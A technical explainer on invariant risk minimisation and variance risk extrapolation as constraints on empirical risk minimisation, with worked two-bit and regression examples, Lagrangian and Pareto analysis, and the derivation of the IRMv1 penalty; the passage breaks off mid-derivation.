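# IRM and V-REx as constraints on empirical risk minimisation

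## Environments, risks and what the average loss misses

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are methods for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from sources not seen in training. Both address out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which concerns models used on data that differ from their training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. IRM and V-REx also aim for a low average loss, but they add a second quantity, computed from the differences between the sources, that must stay small. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed IRM, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) proposed V-REx.

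Both papers illustrate the problem with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by using the colour of the landscape. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but it draws on an observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that recognition algorithms found cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a medical example, in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on the metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

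The landscape and the metal token are spurious features, which are input features whose relation to the label changes between conditions. The average loss does not distinguish them from other features. Ye and colleagues explain that training will favour a spurious feature if it goes with the label in most training examples and is easier to learn than the real one. A few counterexamples in the training set may not help much. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, hypothesises that a network learns the simple pattern for the majority of examples and memorises the exceptions one by one. Such a network can label every training picture correctly, including those of cows on beaches, and still get new beach cows wrong.

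### Environments and risk

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own probability distribution over inputs and labels. Different countries, hospitals or years can be different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one environment and 90% in another stand on green pasture, because the photographers worked in different countries. Green is associated with the label "cow" in both environments, but not equally strongly, and that difference is the only sign in the data that the association might not hold elsewhere.

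Common practice discards information about environments. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but when MNIST was built from it, the writers were shuffled so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass and removes the record of what was stable from writer to writer. Splitting a shuffled dataset at random does not recover the environments, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it on an arbitrary variable gives different distributions, but may create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation being sought. Lopez-Paz concedes that there is still no general recipe for choosing environments and calls this a central obstacle.

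The risk of a predictor f in an environment e is its expected loss there:

R(f, e) = the expected value of loss(f(X), Y), for inputs X and labels Y drawn from e.

The average training loss, or in-distribution loss, is the mean of these risks over the training environments. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. (If one environment supplied more examples than another, pooling the data gives it more weight; with equal amounts, pooling the examples and averaging the risks come to the same thing.)

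What one would like to minimise is the OOD risk, the highest risk over all the environments that the predictor might meet:

OOD risk of f = the maximum of R(f, e) over all environments e, seen and unseen.

Risk in unseen environments can't be measured during training because there are no data from them. It is also undefined until someone specifies which environments count. Arjovsky and colleagues start with a broad set that includes environments in which the Sun has been switched off, but later admit only changes that leave the label predictable from its causes. Krueger and colleagues state that no model can generalise to arbitrary environments, so the choice of set is itself an assumption about which environments may occur in the future.

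### The two-bit example

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a case small enough to check by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and so are the two inputs, X1 and X2. X1 disagrees with Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment, while X2 disagrees with Y with probability β, which varies between environments. Given Y, X1 and X2 are independent. In the animal pictures, X1 corresponds to the shape of the animal and X2 to the colour of the ground.

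In this example, α = 0.25, the two training environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and the test environment has β = 0.9, so the second bit usually disagrees with the label at test time. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label, so the ERM predictor outputs the mean label among the training examples with a given input. Pooling the two training environments in equal parts is equivalent to using a single environment with β = 0.15. When both bits are +1, the label is +1 with weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and −1 with weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which gives a mean of 0.6/0.675 ≈ 0.889. The same calculation gives the predictions for the other three inputs.

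| ERM predictor | X2 = +1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 0.889 | −0.308 |
| X1 = −1 | 0.308 | −0.889 |

The prediction always has the same sign as X2. That is reasonable on the training data, where X2 is right 85% of the time and X1 only 75%.

The alternative is to use X1 alone. Whatever β is, three quarters of the examples with X1 = +1 have the label +1 and one quarter have −1, so their mean label is 0.5. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM in its exact form selects this predictor here. It is an invariant predictor, roughly one that uses its features in the best possible way in every environment.

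| Invariant predictor | X2 = +1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 = −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The risks of the two, with those of the zero predictor (the model that outputs zero for every input) for comparison, are these:

| Predictor | β = 0.1 (training) | β = 0.2 (training) | Average training loss | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Invariant | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
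| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM has by far the lowest average training loss, since that is what it minimises. In the test environment it gives the wrong sign 90% of the time, and its loss is almost twice that of the zero predictor, which ignores its input. ERM's risk rises linearly with β, as about 0.065 + 1.023β, so it stays below the invariant predictor's risk until β reaches roughly 0.30 and below the zero predictor's until about 0.43. ERM is therefore the better choice for someone who expects only mild changes in β.

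If β can be anything between 0 and 1, no predictor has a lower OOD risk than the invariant predictor. When β = 0.5, the second bit is random, so the best possible predictor uses X1 alone and has a risk of 0.375. The ERM predictor's OOD risk approaches 1.087 as β nears 1.

This argument assumes that α will stay at 0.25 in a new environment because it did so in both training environments while β changed. No calculation on those two environments can rule out a test environment with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, where the bit with the previously stable relationship to the label is the one that flips. The invariant predictor would then have a risk of 1.025, compared with 0.364 for the ERM predictor.

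One piece of algebra will be of use later. Both predictors in the tables are odd, meaning that reversing both input bits reverses the sign of the output. An odd predictor on two bits has only two free values, its output at (+1, +1) and its output at (+1, −1), and so one can always write it as

f = w1·X1 + w2·X2,

where w1 is half the sum of those two values and w2 half their difference. ERM gives w1 = 0.291 and w2 = 0.598; the invariant predictor has w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0; the zero predictor has zeros for both. With a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, the average agreement of each bit with the label, the risk is

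R = ½ (1 + w1² + w2² − 2a·w1 − 2b·w2 + 2ab·w1·w2).

Every risk quoted above comes out of this formula.

### Colored MNIST

The two-bit example is an abstraction of Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues built to test IRM on neural networks. They give each grey MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one. They copy the final label to a colour bit and flip that bit with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. They colour the image red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

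The digit corresponds to X1 and the colour to X2, with the same α and the same values of β. A network that reads digits perfectly and uses nothing else can be right 75% of the time in any of the three environments, while a network trained by ERM does worse than chance in the third. This task is harder than the X1 and X2 example because the network has to learn digit shapes from pixels, while colour is easy to detect. It is still in use. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varies the gap between the flip rates of the training environments to control how much evidence they provide against relying on colour.

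### Guarding against the worst training environment

An obvious alternative to minimising the average risk is to minimise the highest risk among the groups in the training data, which here are the training environments. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) calls this group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and derives it from the broader aim of performing well on every mixture of those groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its parts, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst single group. This guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments. In the two-bit example, mixing β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 gives an environment with β between those values, and 0.9 is far outside that range. Group DRO in this case fits the harder environment, β = 0.2. The resulting predictor has w1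 = 0.352 and w2 = 0.495 and relies on the second bit a little less than ERM does, but its test risk is 0.834, still well above the zero predictor's 0.5.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, a minimiser of the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Reweighting the environments will not remove a feature that helps in all of them.

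Group DRO suits test data that are a mixture of known groups. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. A standard ERM network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Both ERM and group DRO could fit every training image, however, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so the worst training risk no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones. Group DRO reached 84.6% in the worst group only with regularisation strong enough to keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A perfect fit also makes the risks of the training environments equal, so their variance is zero whatever features the network used.

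### Changes in the inputs and changes in their meaning

Environments can differ in two ways, which require different remedies. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then has to label cartoons. In the second case, which Krueger and colleagues call concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input can have a different label.

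The two-bit example contains both kinds of shift. An input with both bits at +1 makes up 35% of the data when β = 0.1 and 15% when β = 0.9, which is a change in the inputs. The label for that input is +1 in 96% of cases in the first environment and 25% in the second. This second change causes the problem, because no single prediction for the input can suit both environments. Under covariate shift alone, the best prediction for each input would be the same everywhere, and a sufficiently flexible model with enough data could learn it by ERM. Problems would arise with inputs that were rare or absent in training.

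The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift also blurs when two environments have no inputs in common, because we cannot compare their labels for the same input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the label given the input is then ill-defined. For example, we call the change from photographs of cats to cartoon cats covariate shift because we know what a cat is, but we could not establish from the photographs alone that the cartoons should have the same label.

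How often the harmful kind occurs is disputed, and Arjovsky and colleagues debate the question through a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. When people label images by looking at them, the label depends on the image in much the same way in every environment, which may be why ERM does so well on standard image tasks. When the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, the label does not come from the image, and their relation may well change between environments.

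## Minimising average loss subject to bounds on out-of-distribution terms

Since OOD risk cannot be measured in training, IRM and V-REx each put an OOD term in its place, a number that anyone can compute for a model from the training environments alone. If the average training loss remains the quantity to minimise and both terms have an upper limit, the problem is

minimise L_ERM(f) over all models f, subject to L_IRM(f) ≤ ε1 and L_VREx(f) ≤ ε2.

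*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses L_ERM for the average training loss, L_IRM for the IRMv1 penalty summed over the training environments, and L_VREx for the variance of the training risks. For now, it is enough to know that the two OOD terms, L_IRM and L_VREx, cannot be negative and that a small value is supposed to indicate that the model will also perform well outside the training environments. The user chooses the tolerances ε1 and ε2.

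A model that meets both bounds has small OOD terms on the training environments, but this implies nothing about its OOD risk without a further assumption about how unseen environments resemble the training ones. In the two-bit example, both terms are exactly zero for the invariant predictor and the zero predictor, yet the invariant predictor does badly if the first bit is the one that flips in a new environment.

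Minimising training loss with the IRM term held at zero can also select the wrong model. Huh and Baidya (2022) show this in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, using a regression with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two training environments. Only four linear models bring the IRM term to exactly zero: the invariant one, the zero predictor and two that use the spurious feature. One of those two has a lower training loss than the invariant model, so a perfect solver would return it.

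### Feasible models and the price of a bound

The feasible set consists of the models that meet every constraint, and the solution is the feasible model with the lowest average loss. A constraint is active when the solution is at the bound and loosening the bound would lower the average loss. In the two-bit example, the ERM predictor has L_IRM = 0.0036 and L_VREx = 0.0026. If the tolerances are above those values, the ERM predictor is feasible and is therefore the solution, so both constraints are inactive.

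Bounding only the variance gives an example of an active constraint. With two environments, the variance is the square of half the difference between their risks. For f = w1·X1 + w2·X2, the risk formula gives a variance of 0.01·w2²·(1 − 0.5·w1)². A search over w1 and w2 for the lowest average loss under each bound gives the following values.

| Bound ε2 | Largest allowed difference between training risks | Lowest average loss | Multiplier | Risk at β = 0.9 |
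|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | unbounded | 0.375 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.314 | 262 | 0.464 |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.237 | 32 | 0.711 |
| 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.220 | 6.7 | 0.891 |
| 0.0026 (ERM) | 0.102 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.985 |

The multiplier comes from the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a non-negative weight:

L_ERM(f) + λ1·(L_IRM(f) − ε1) + λ2·(L_VREx(f) − ε2).

Suppose an opponent picks the weights to make this sum as large as possible. If a model violates a bound, the opponent can raise the matching weight without limit. If the model meets both bounds, the opponent can do no better than set both weights to zero, which leaves the average loss. Minimising the sum over models against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

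At the solution, the multiplier is the rate at which the average loss falls as the bound loosens. At ε2 = 0.001 the multiplier is 32, so raising the bound by 0.0001 lowers the average loss by about 0.003. An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, because loosening it does not lower the average loss.

The first row of the table is an equality constraint in disguise, since a quantity that cannot be negative and must not exceed zero has to equal zero. Its price has no upper limit because the variance is a square. Raising the bound from 0 to 0.0001 already lets the two risks differ by 0.02, which saves 0.061 of average loss. Without the square, the same requirement is R1 − R2 = 0, and it has an ordinary price of 3.5 per unit of difference between the risks. (The multiplier of an equality can have either sign, because the constraint can hold the solution back from either side.)

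Most implementations penalise the square of the constrained quantity. Huh and Baidya point out that the weight on this penalty must grow without limit during training to approximate the exact constraint, which makes training unstable and slow to converge.

### Weights, tolerances and Pareto fronts

One common alternative to the constrained problem is to choose weights c1 and c2 before training and minimise L_ERM + c1·L_IRM + c2·L_VREx. IRMv1 and V-REx usually take this form. This resembles the Lagrangian, but the weights stay fixed during training and the objective has no tolerances.

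The other is to treat the three quantities as separate objectives, with neither weights nor bounds. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the values that such models reach make up the Pareto front. The user then picks a point on the front. (Chen and colleagues built a training method on this view.)

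A fixed weight can miss part of the front. Take five models with one OOD term and these invented values:

| Model | Average loss | OOD term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.07 |

B dominates E, and the other four models are Pareto optimal. Someone who can accept an OOD term of at most 0.06 should choose B, which has the lowest average loss of the three models that qualify. But no weight c makes B the minimiser of average loss plus c times the OOD term. B beats A only if 0.30 + 0.06c is less than 0.20 + 0.10c, which requires c above 2.5, and it beats C only if 0.30 + 0.06c is less than 0.34 + 0.02c, which requires c below 1. As c rises, the minimiser changes from A to C at 1.75 and from C to D at 8. A violates the bound. C satisfies it with an OOD term of 0.02, but its average loss is 0.04 higher than B's.

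On a graph of average loss against the OOD term, B lies above the straight line from A to C. At B's OOD term of 0.06, the line is at 0.27, while B's loss is 0.30. If B's loss had been 0.26, below the line, any weight on the OOD term between 1.5 and 2 would have selected it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state that a weighted sum reaches only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, while a constraint can reach every Pareto-optimal point. In their example, cos x is minimised for x between 0 and π/2 while sin x is kept at or below some ε between 0 and 1, and the solution is x = arcsin ε. With a weight below 1 on sin x, the minimiser of the weighted sum is π/2, which breaks the bound. With a weight above 1, it is 0, where cos x is largest. Using the correct multiplier as the fixed weight does not help, because the trade-off curve is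 a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the weighted sum is still minimised at an endpoint.

Bounding a term and penalising it with a fixed weight agree when the objective and the constraints are convex and the weight equals the multiplier. They can also agree in a non-convex problem if its Pareto front is convex, as in the variance-bounded two-bit problem. There, the multiplier falls steadily as the bound loosens, so a fixed weight of about 32 on the variance returns the same model as a bound of 0.001. A fixed weight can match any bound except exactly zero.

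It is hard to know in advance whether the front for a given network has a stretch like the one around B. As Ramirez and colleagues observe, checking would require knowing the trade-off curve near the bound, which would mean solving the constrained problem.

### Reading a tolerance and reading a weight

A bound of 0.0001 on the variance means that the two training risks differ by at most 0.02, and anyone with the training data can check whether a model meets it. The weight that gives the same model is 262, but nobody could infer the difference between the risks from that number without training the model first. Ramirez and colleagues add that bounds help with accountability, because raising a tolerance visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a weight relaxes it just as much but can pass for routine tuning.

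Suitable weights are also hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of that target. Weights up to 1 gave at most 54%, and larger ones gave 75% or more. When they instead stated the bound and let the multiplier adjust during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for the multiplier hit the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search between two neighbouring weights might have found one that worked. In another experiment, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, a search over weights took seven full training runs.

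Their argument applies to non-negotiable requirements, such as a memory limit on a phone. They accept that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold, and L_IRM and L_VREx are such proxies. A hospital, for example, wants a network that works on next year's patients, but it has no independent reason to require a variance of 0.0001. The accountability argument is therefore weaker for OOD terms than for a memory limit. The other two advantages still hold: a bound can reach more of the front, and its value has a meaning before training starts.

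### What theory offers for neural networks

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly when the model is a neural network, so many methods work on its dual. For given multipliers, the dual method minimises the Lagrangian over models, which is ordinary unconstrained training. It then looks for the multipliers that make this minimum as large as possible. The resulting value cannot exceed the constrained optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

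The invented front has such a gap. With the bound set at 0.06, the Lagrangian is 0.20 + 0.04λ for model A, 0.30 for B and 0.34 − 0.04λ for C. The minimum of the three is largest at λ = 1.75, where A and C tie at 0.27. The lowest loss that meets the bound is B's 0.30, so the gap is 0.03, which is also B's height above the line from A to C.

One would expect large gaps for neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, explain why the gap can nevertheless be small. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the output of the network. If one could choose any function at all, instead of a setting of weights, the problem would be convex and would have no gap, provided that some function meets every bound with room to spare. A large network can come close to any such function.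 The gap is then at most

M·ν·(1 + the sum of the multipliers),

where M limits how fast the losses change with the output, and ν measures how far the best network can be from the function it has to imitate. The multipliers belong to a slightly altered version of the problem. A richer network makes ν smaller. A demanding constraint has a high price and makes the bound on the gap looser.

In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) also account for finite data. With high probability, some minimiser of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers meets every constraint up to a sampling error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A fixed weighted sum has no comparable guarantee, because classical learning theory covers only the sum, which can generalise even when one of its terms gets worse on new data.

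That result holds only for some minimisers of the Lagrangian, and others may violate the constraints. Elenter and colleagues show this in a fairness task, where the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations after its accuracy had settled. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore probably have given an infeasible model. They also prove that the violation is small for sufficiently rich networks, under additional conditions on the curvature of the dual problem.

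Chamon and colleagues also warn about bounds with no slack. In their example there are two candidate models, and the better one meets two constraints exactly. On a finite sample, an error in either direction makes it violate one of the constraints, so solving the sampled problem returns the worse model with probability one, at a loss of 1/8 instead of 1/16. Requiring L_VREx = 0 on real data causes the same difficulty, because even a truly invariant predictor will have slightly different average losses on two finite samples.

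### Model-based domain generalisation

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, applied this theory to unseen environments, which they call domains. They start from the OOD risk itself and make two assumptions. The first is that a function G turns an underlying input x into its version in environment e, written G(x, e). In their medical example, x is a group of cells and G(x, e) is hospital e's image of them, made with its own stains and lighting. The second is that the environment does not affect the label, so all variation across environments is covariate shift.

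Suppose now that a predictor gives the same output for every version of an input, so that f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every e. The output does not change between environments and neither does the label, so the risk is the same everywhere. Among such predictors there is no worst environment to search for, and the problem becomes

minimise R(f), subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every environment e.

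Under the two assumptions, meeting this constraint does control OOD risk, which a bound on L_IRM or L_VREx does not do by itself. Exact equality is hard to enforce in a network, so Robey and colleagues allow an average distance of up to γ between the two outputs in each environment. They then show that the value of the dual problem on N training examples differs from the value of the original problem by at most

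L·γ + k·ν·(1 + the total of the multipliers) + a term of order √(log N / N).

The first part comes from the slack. L is the rate at which the optimal loss changes with γ, and it equals the sum of the exact problem's multipliers when that problem has no duality gap. The second part is the network's approximation error, with a constant k, and the third comes from sampling. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), restates the formulation and the bound under the same two assumptions.

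The bound assumes G is known. In most applications nobody has a formula for it, so Robey and colleagues train an image-translation network on the training environments to approximate it. They acknowledge that such a network cannot capture everything that might vary in unseen environments, and the bound has no term for the resulting error.

### From this theory to the IRM and V-REx terms

Restricting the problem to covariate shift excludes cases, such as the two-bit example, for which Arjovsky, Krueger and their colleagues designed their methods. Robey and colleagues note that Colored MNIST breaks their assumption too, although their algorithm did well on it.

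The two-bit version suggests why it could. Let G flip the second bit. A predictor that gives the same output before and after the flip cannot use that bit, and the best predictor that uses only the first bit is the invariant one. The constraint works here because G already identifies the bit to ignore, whereas IRM and V-REx have to infer it from differences between the environments.

The form of the constraints is a second obstacle. In the theory of Chamon and colleagues, each constraint limits the expected value of a loss on single examples from one distribution. L_IRM is instead a sum of squared expected values, and L_VREx compares expected values from several distributions. The theorems also require a model that keeps each constrained term strictly below its bound, which is impossible when the bound on a non-negative term is zero.

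The two terms are also not convex in the model's output, and averaging the outputs of two feasible models can give an infeasible one. The zero predictor and the invariant predictor 0.5·X1 both have L_IRM = 0, but their average, 0.25·X1, has L_IRM = 0.0078. That is more than twice the value for ERM, although 0.25·X1 does not use the spurious bit. For the variance term, the predictor 2·X1 + X2 has a risk of 2 in both training environments and the zero predictor has a risk of 0.5 in both, so each has zero variance. Their average, X1 + 0.5·X2, has risks of 0.425 and 0.475, so its variance is not zero.

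Rewriting the constraint removes part of the difficulty. With two environments, bounding the variance is the same as bounding R1 − R2 from above and below. That difference is an expected loss over the pooled data if examples from the second environment count negatively, but counting them negatively makes the loss non-convex. Chamon and colleagues cover some non-convex losses, but for classification they require inputs that vary continuously, which excludes the two-bit example with its four possible inputs. Applying their theorem to V-REx in this way would go beyond the published results, and the guarantee would cover new examples from the training environments, not from unseen environments.

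## The IRM constraint and what satisfying it shows

The L_IRM term approximates a stricter condition, which Arjovsky and colleagues state for a predictor with two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier g turns the features into a prediction, so that f(x) = g(Φ(x)). The IRM constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in every training environment at once. The exact problem is to

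minimise the sum of R(g∘Φ, e) over the training environments, choosing both Φ and g,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower risk than g.

A predictor that satisfies the constraint need not be the best possible one in any environment, because Φ may have discarded useful information. The constraint only requires that refitting the classifier on the same features in any single environment would not improve the predictor there.

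For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction from a set of features depends only on the mean label given those features. The constraint is then equivalent to

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for every feature value h that the environments share.

In the two-bit example, a representation sorts the four possible inputs into groups. Keeping both bits puts each input in its own group, which violates the constraint because the mean label when both bits are +1 is 0.929 at β = 0.1 but 0.846 at β = 0.2. Sorting by the first bit satisfies it, with mean labels of 0.5 and −0.5 whatever β is. Kamath and colleagues checked all 15 possible groups and found that only two other ways of sorting the inputs satisfy the constraint. One puts all four inputs together, and the other sorts them by whether the two bits agree. Every group in both has a mean label of zero, so both give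 the zero predictor. The exact constraint therefore allows two predictors, 0 and 0.5·X1, and the second has the lower loss.

### A regression with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the idea with a regression in which one input causes the label and the other is an effect of it:

X1 = noise with variance σ²,
Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²,
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1 for X1 alone, σ²/(σ² + ½) for X2 alone, and 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) for the two together. (The paper prints σ in these formulas where it means the variance.)

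| Inputs used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both environments, and IRM selects it. Its mean squared error in training is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while ERM on the pooled data, with coefficients 0.0625 and 0.9375, has an error below 1 in both. Lopez-Paz notes more generally that a model of the true process can have a higher training error than a model of spurious correlations.

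The environments that Arjovsky and colleagues want to cover include one where somebody sets X2 to 1,000,000. ERM would then predict about 937,500, while the prediction from the regression on X1 would not change. Because X2 can be arbitrarily large, only the regression on X1 has finite OOD risk. X1 is also the cause of Y. The environments they allow all leave the mean of Y given its causes unchanged, and a predictor is invariant across all of these environments exactly when it predicts Y from its direct causes alone.

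Two older approaches reject X1 here. One looks for features whose distribution is the same in every environment, but the variance of X1 doubles from the first environment to the second. The other, invariant causal prediction, looks for inputs whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment, but the variance of those errors also doubles. IRM's constraint is weaker because it compares only the mean of Y given the features, and the mean of Y given X1 equals X1 in both environments.

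Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated a larger version with ten-dimensional X1 and X2 and three training environments. Some of the eight set-ups added hidden common causes or scrambled the inputs. In all eight, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction did.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The exact problem is bi-level because checking a single representation requires solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues develop a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps.

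They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty for the gap between g and the best classifier in each environment. They also restrict g to linear functions, with a coefficient vector v. For squared error the best coefficients in environment e have a closed form (with Φ written as a row of features):

v_e = E[ΦᵀΦ]⁻¹ E[ΦᵀY].

The squared distance between v and v_e works poorly as a penalty, although it seems a natural choice. In the regression example with σ² = 10, the representation (X1, k·X2), where k scales X2, and the classifier v = (1, 0) give a squared distance of 0.83·(1 + 1/k²) for any nonzero k. The distance is zero at k = 0, the correct value, but about 83 at k = 0.1 and over 8,000 at k = 0.01, so gradient descent would push k away from zero.

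The inverse matrix causes the trouble, so they multiply it out. The penalty becomes

‖E[ΦᵀΦ]v − E[ΦᵀY]‖²,

which measures how far v is from satisfying the normal equations, the equations that define a least-squares solution. In the same example this equals 100k², a smooth curve with its minimum at k = 0.

An optimiser could still shrink the penalty towards zero by repeatedly halving Φ and doubling v, which cuts the penalty to a quarter each time without changing any prediction. Fixing v prevents this without loss of generality, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues choose the simplest fixed classifier, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier multiplies it by 1.0.

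For linear predictors, a theorem justifies using a fixed multiplier of 1.0. Let u be the coefficient vector of the whole predictor. Then u can be written as a linear representation followed by a classifier that is optimal for that representation in every environment if and only if u·∇R_e(u) = 0 in every environment. This expression is the rate at which the risk changes as the multiplier on u moves away from 1.0.

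The last step writes the penalty as a derivative, so that it applies to any convex loss. With s as the multiplier,

L_IRM(f) = the sum over training environments of (dR(s·f, e)/ds at s = 1)².

IRMv1 minimises the sum of the risks plus λ times this penalty. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit example, the derivative is −0.042 at β = 0.1 and +0.042 at β = 0.2. The predictor's outputs would be better if they were 7% larger in the first environment and 8% smaller in the second. The squares of the two derivatives add up to the 0.0036 given earlier. IRMv1 is still the usual form of IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for instance, uses it for text classification.

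### How many environments the linear theory needs

If β were the same in both training environments, the ERM predictor would satisfy the IRM constraint exactly. The constraint can therefore exclude that predictor only if the spurious relation varies between environments, and with many spurious features it has to vary in many ways.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for the linear case. They assume that the label is a linear function of some hidden features plus independent noise with mean zero, and that the inputs are a linear mixture from which one can recover those features. Suppose there are d inputs and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them. If the number of training environments exceeds

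d − r + d/r,

and the environments are different enough from one another, then a predictor that is invariant on the training environments is invariant on all of them. With ten inputs, a representation that keeps five combinations needs more than 7 environments, and one that keeps a single combination needs more than 19. The network for Colored MNIST receives 392 numbers per image. If the linear theorem applied to it, keeping ten combinations would take more than 421 environments, and the task provides two. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

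Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper count of the environments needed for classification. In their model the label is +1 or −1, and every hidden feature is Gaussian with a mean that changes sign with the label. The means of the invariant features are the same in all environments, while those of the spurious features vary. For this result, they assume that the input is a linear function of these features. If the training environments outnumber the spurious dimensions, then apart from degenerate cases every linear solution of the exact IRM problem with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If they do not, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some solution uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so a perfect solver would return a predictor that relies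 on spurious features.

An example with two spurious features and two environments shows why. Suppose all the noise has variance 1. In the first environment, the first spurious feature has mean 1 for positive labels and −1 for negative ones, while the second is pure noise. In the second environment, the features swap roles. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. In a new environment where both features' relations to the label reverse, the sum tends to predict the wrong label. The sum would have failed the constraint if a third training environment had included both features following the label, because it would be twice as informative there.

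Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the damage can be large. With too few environments, a solution that uses only spurious features can make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. They also object that the IRM objective does not control r, the rank on which the earlier theorem depends, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the solution IRM returns.

### Where the two ellipses meet

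Neither theorem covers the two-bit example, where the noise flips bits instead of adding to them. Its geometry is simple enough to examine directly. For squared loss, the derivative in L_IRM equals E[f² − fY], so the penalty is zero exactly when

E[f² − fY] = 0 in every training environment.

For f = w1·X1 + w2·X2, with a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β as before, this becomes

w1² + w2² + 2ab·w1·w2 = a·w1 + b·w2.

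Each environment gives one such equation, and its solutions form an ellipse in the plane of w1 and w2. All rescaled versions of a predictor lie on a straight line through the origin, and the ellipse crosses that line at the best one. A point on the ellipse is therefore only a predictor that rescaling would not improve. The exact constraint is much stronger, because it requires that no function of the features would help.

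A predictor has zero penalty where the ellipses of the two environments meet. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

w2·(2a·w1 − 1) = 0.

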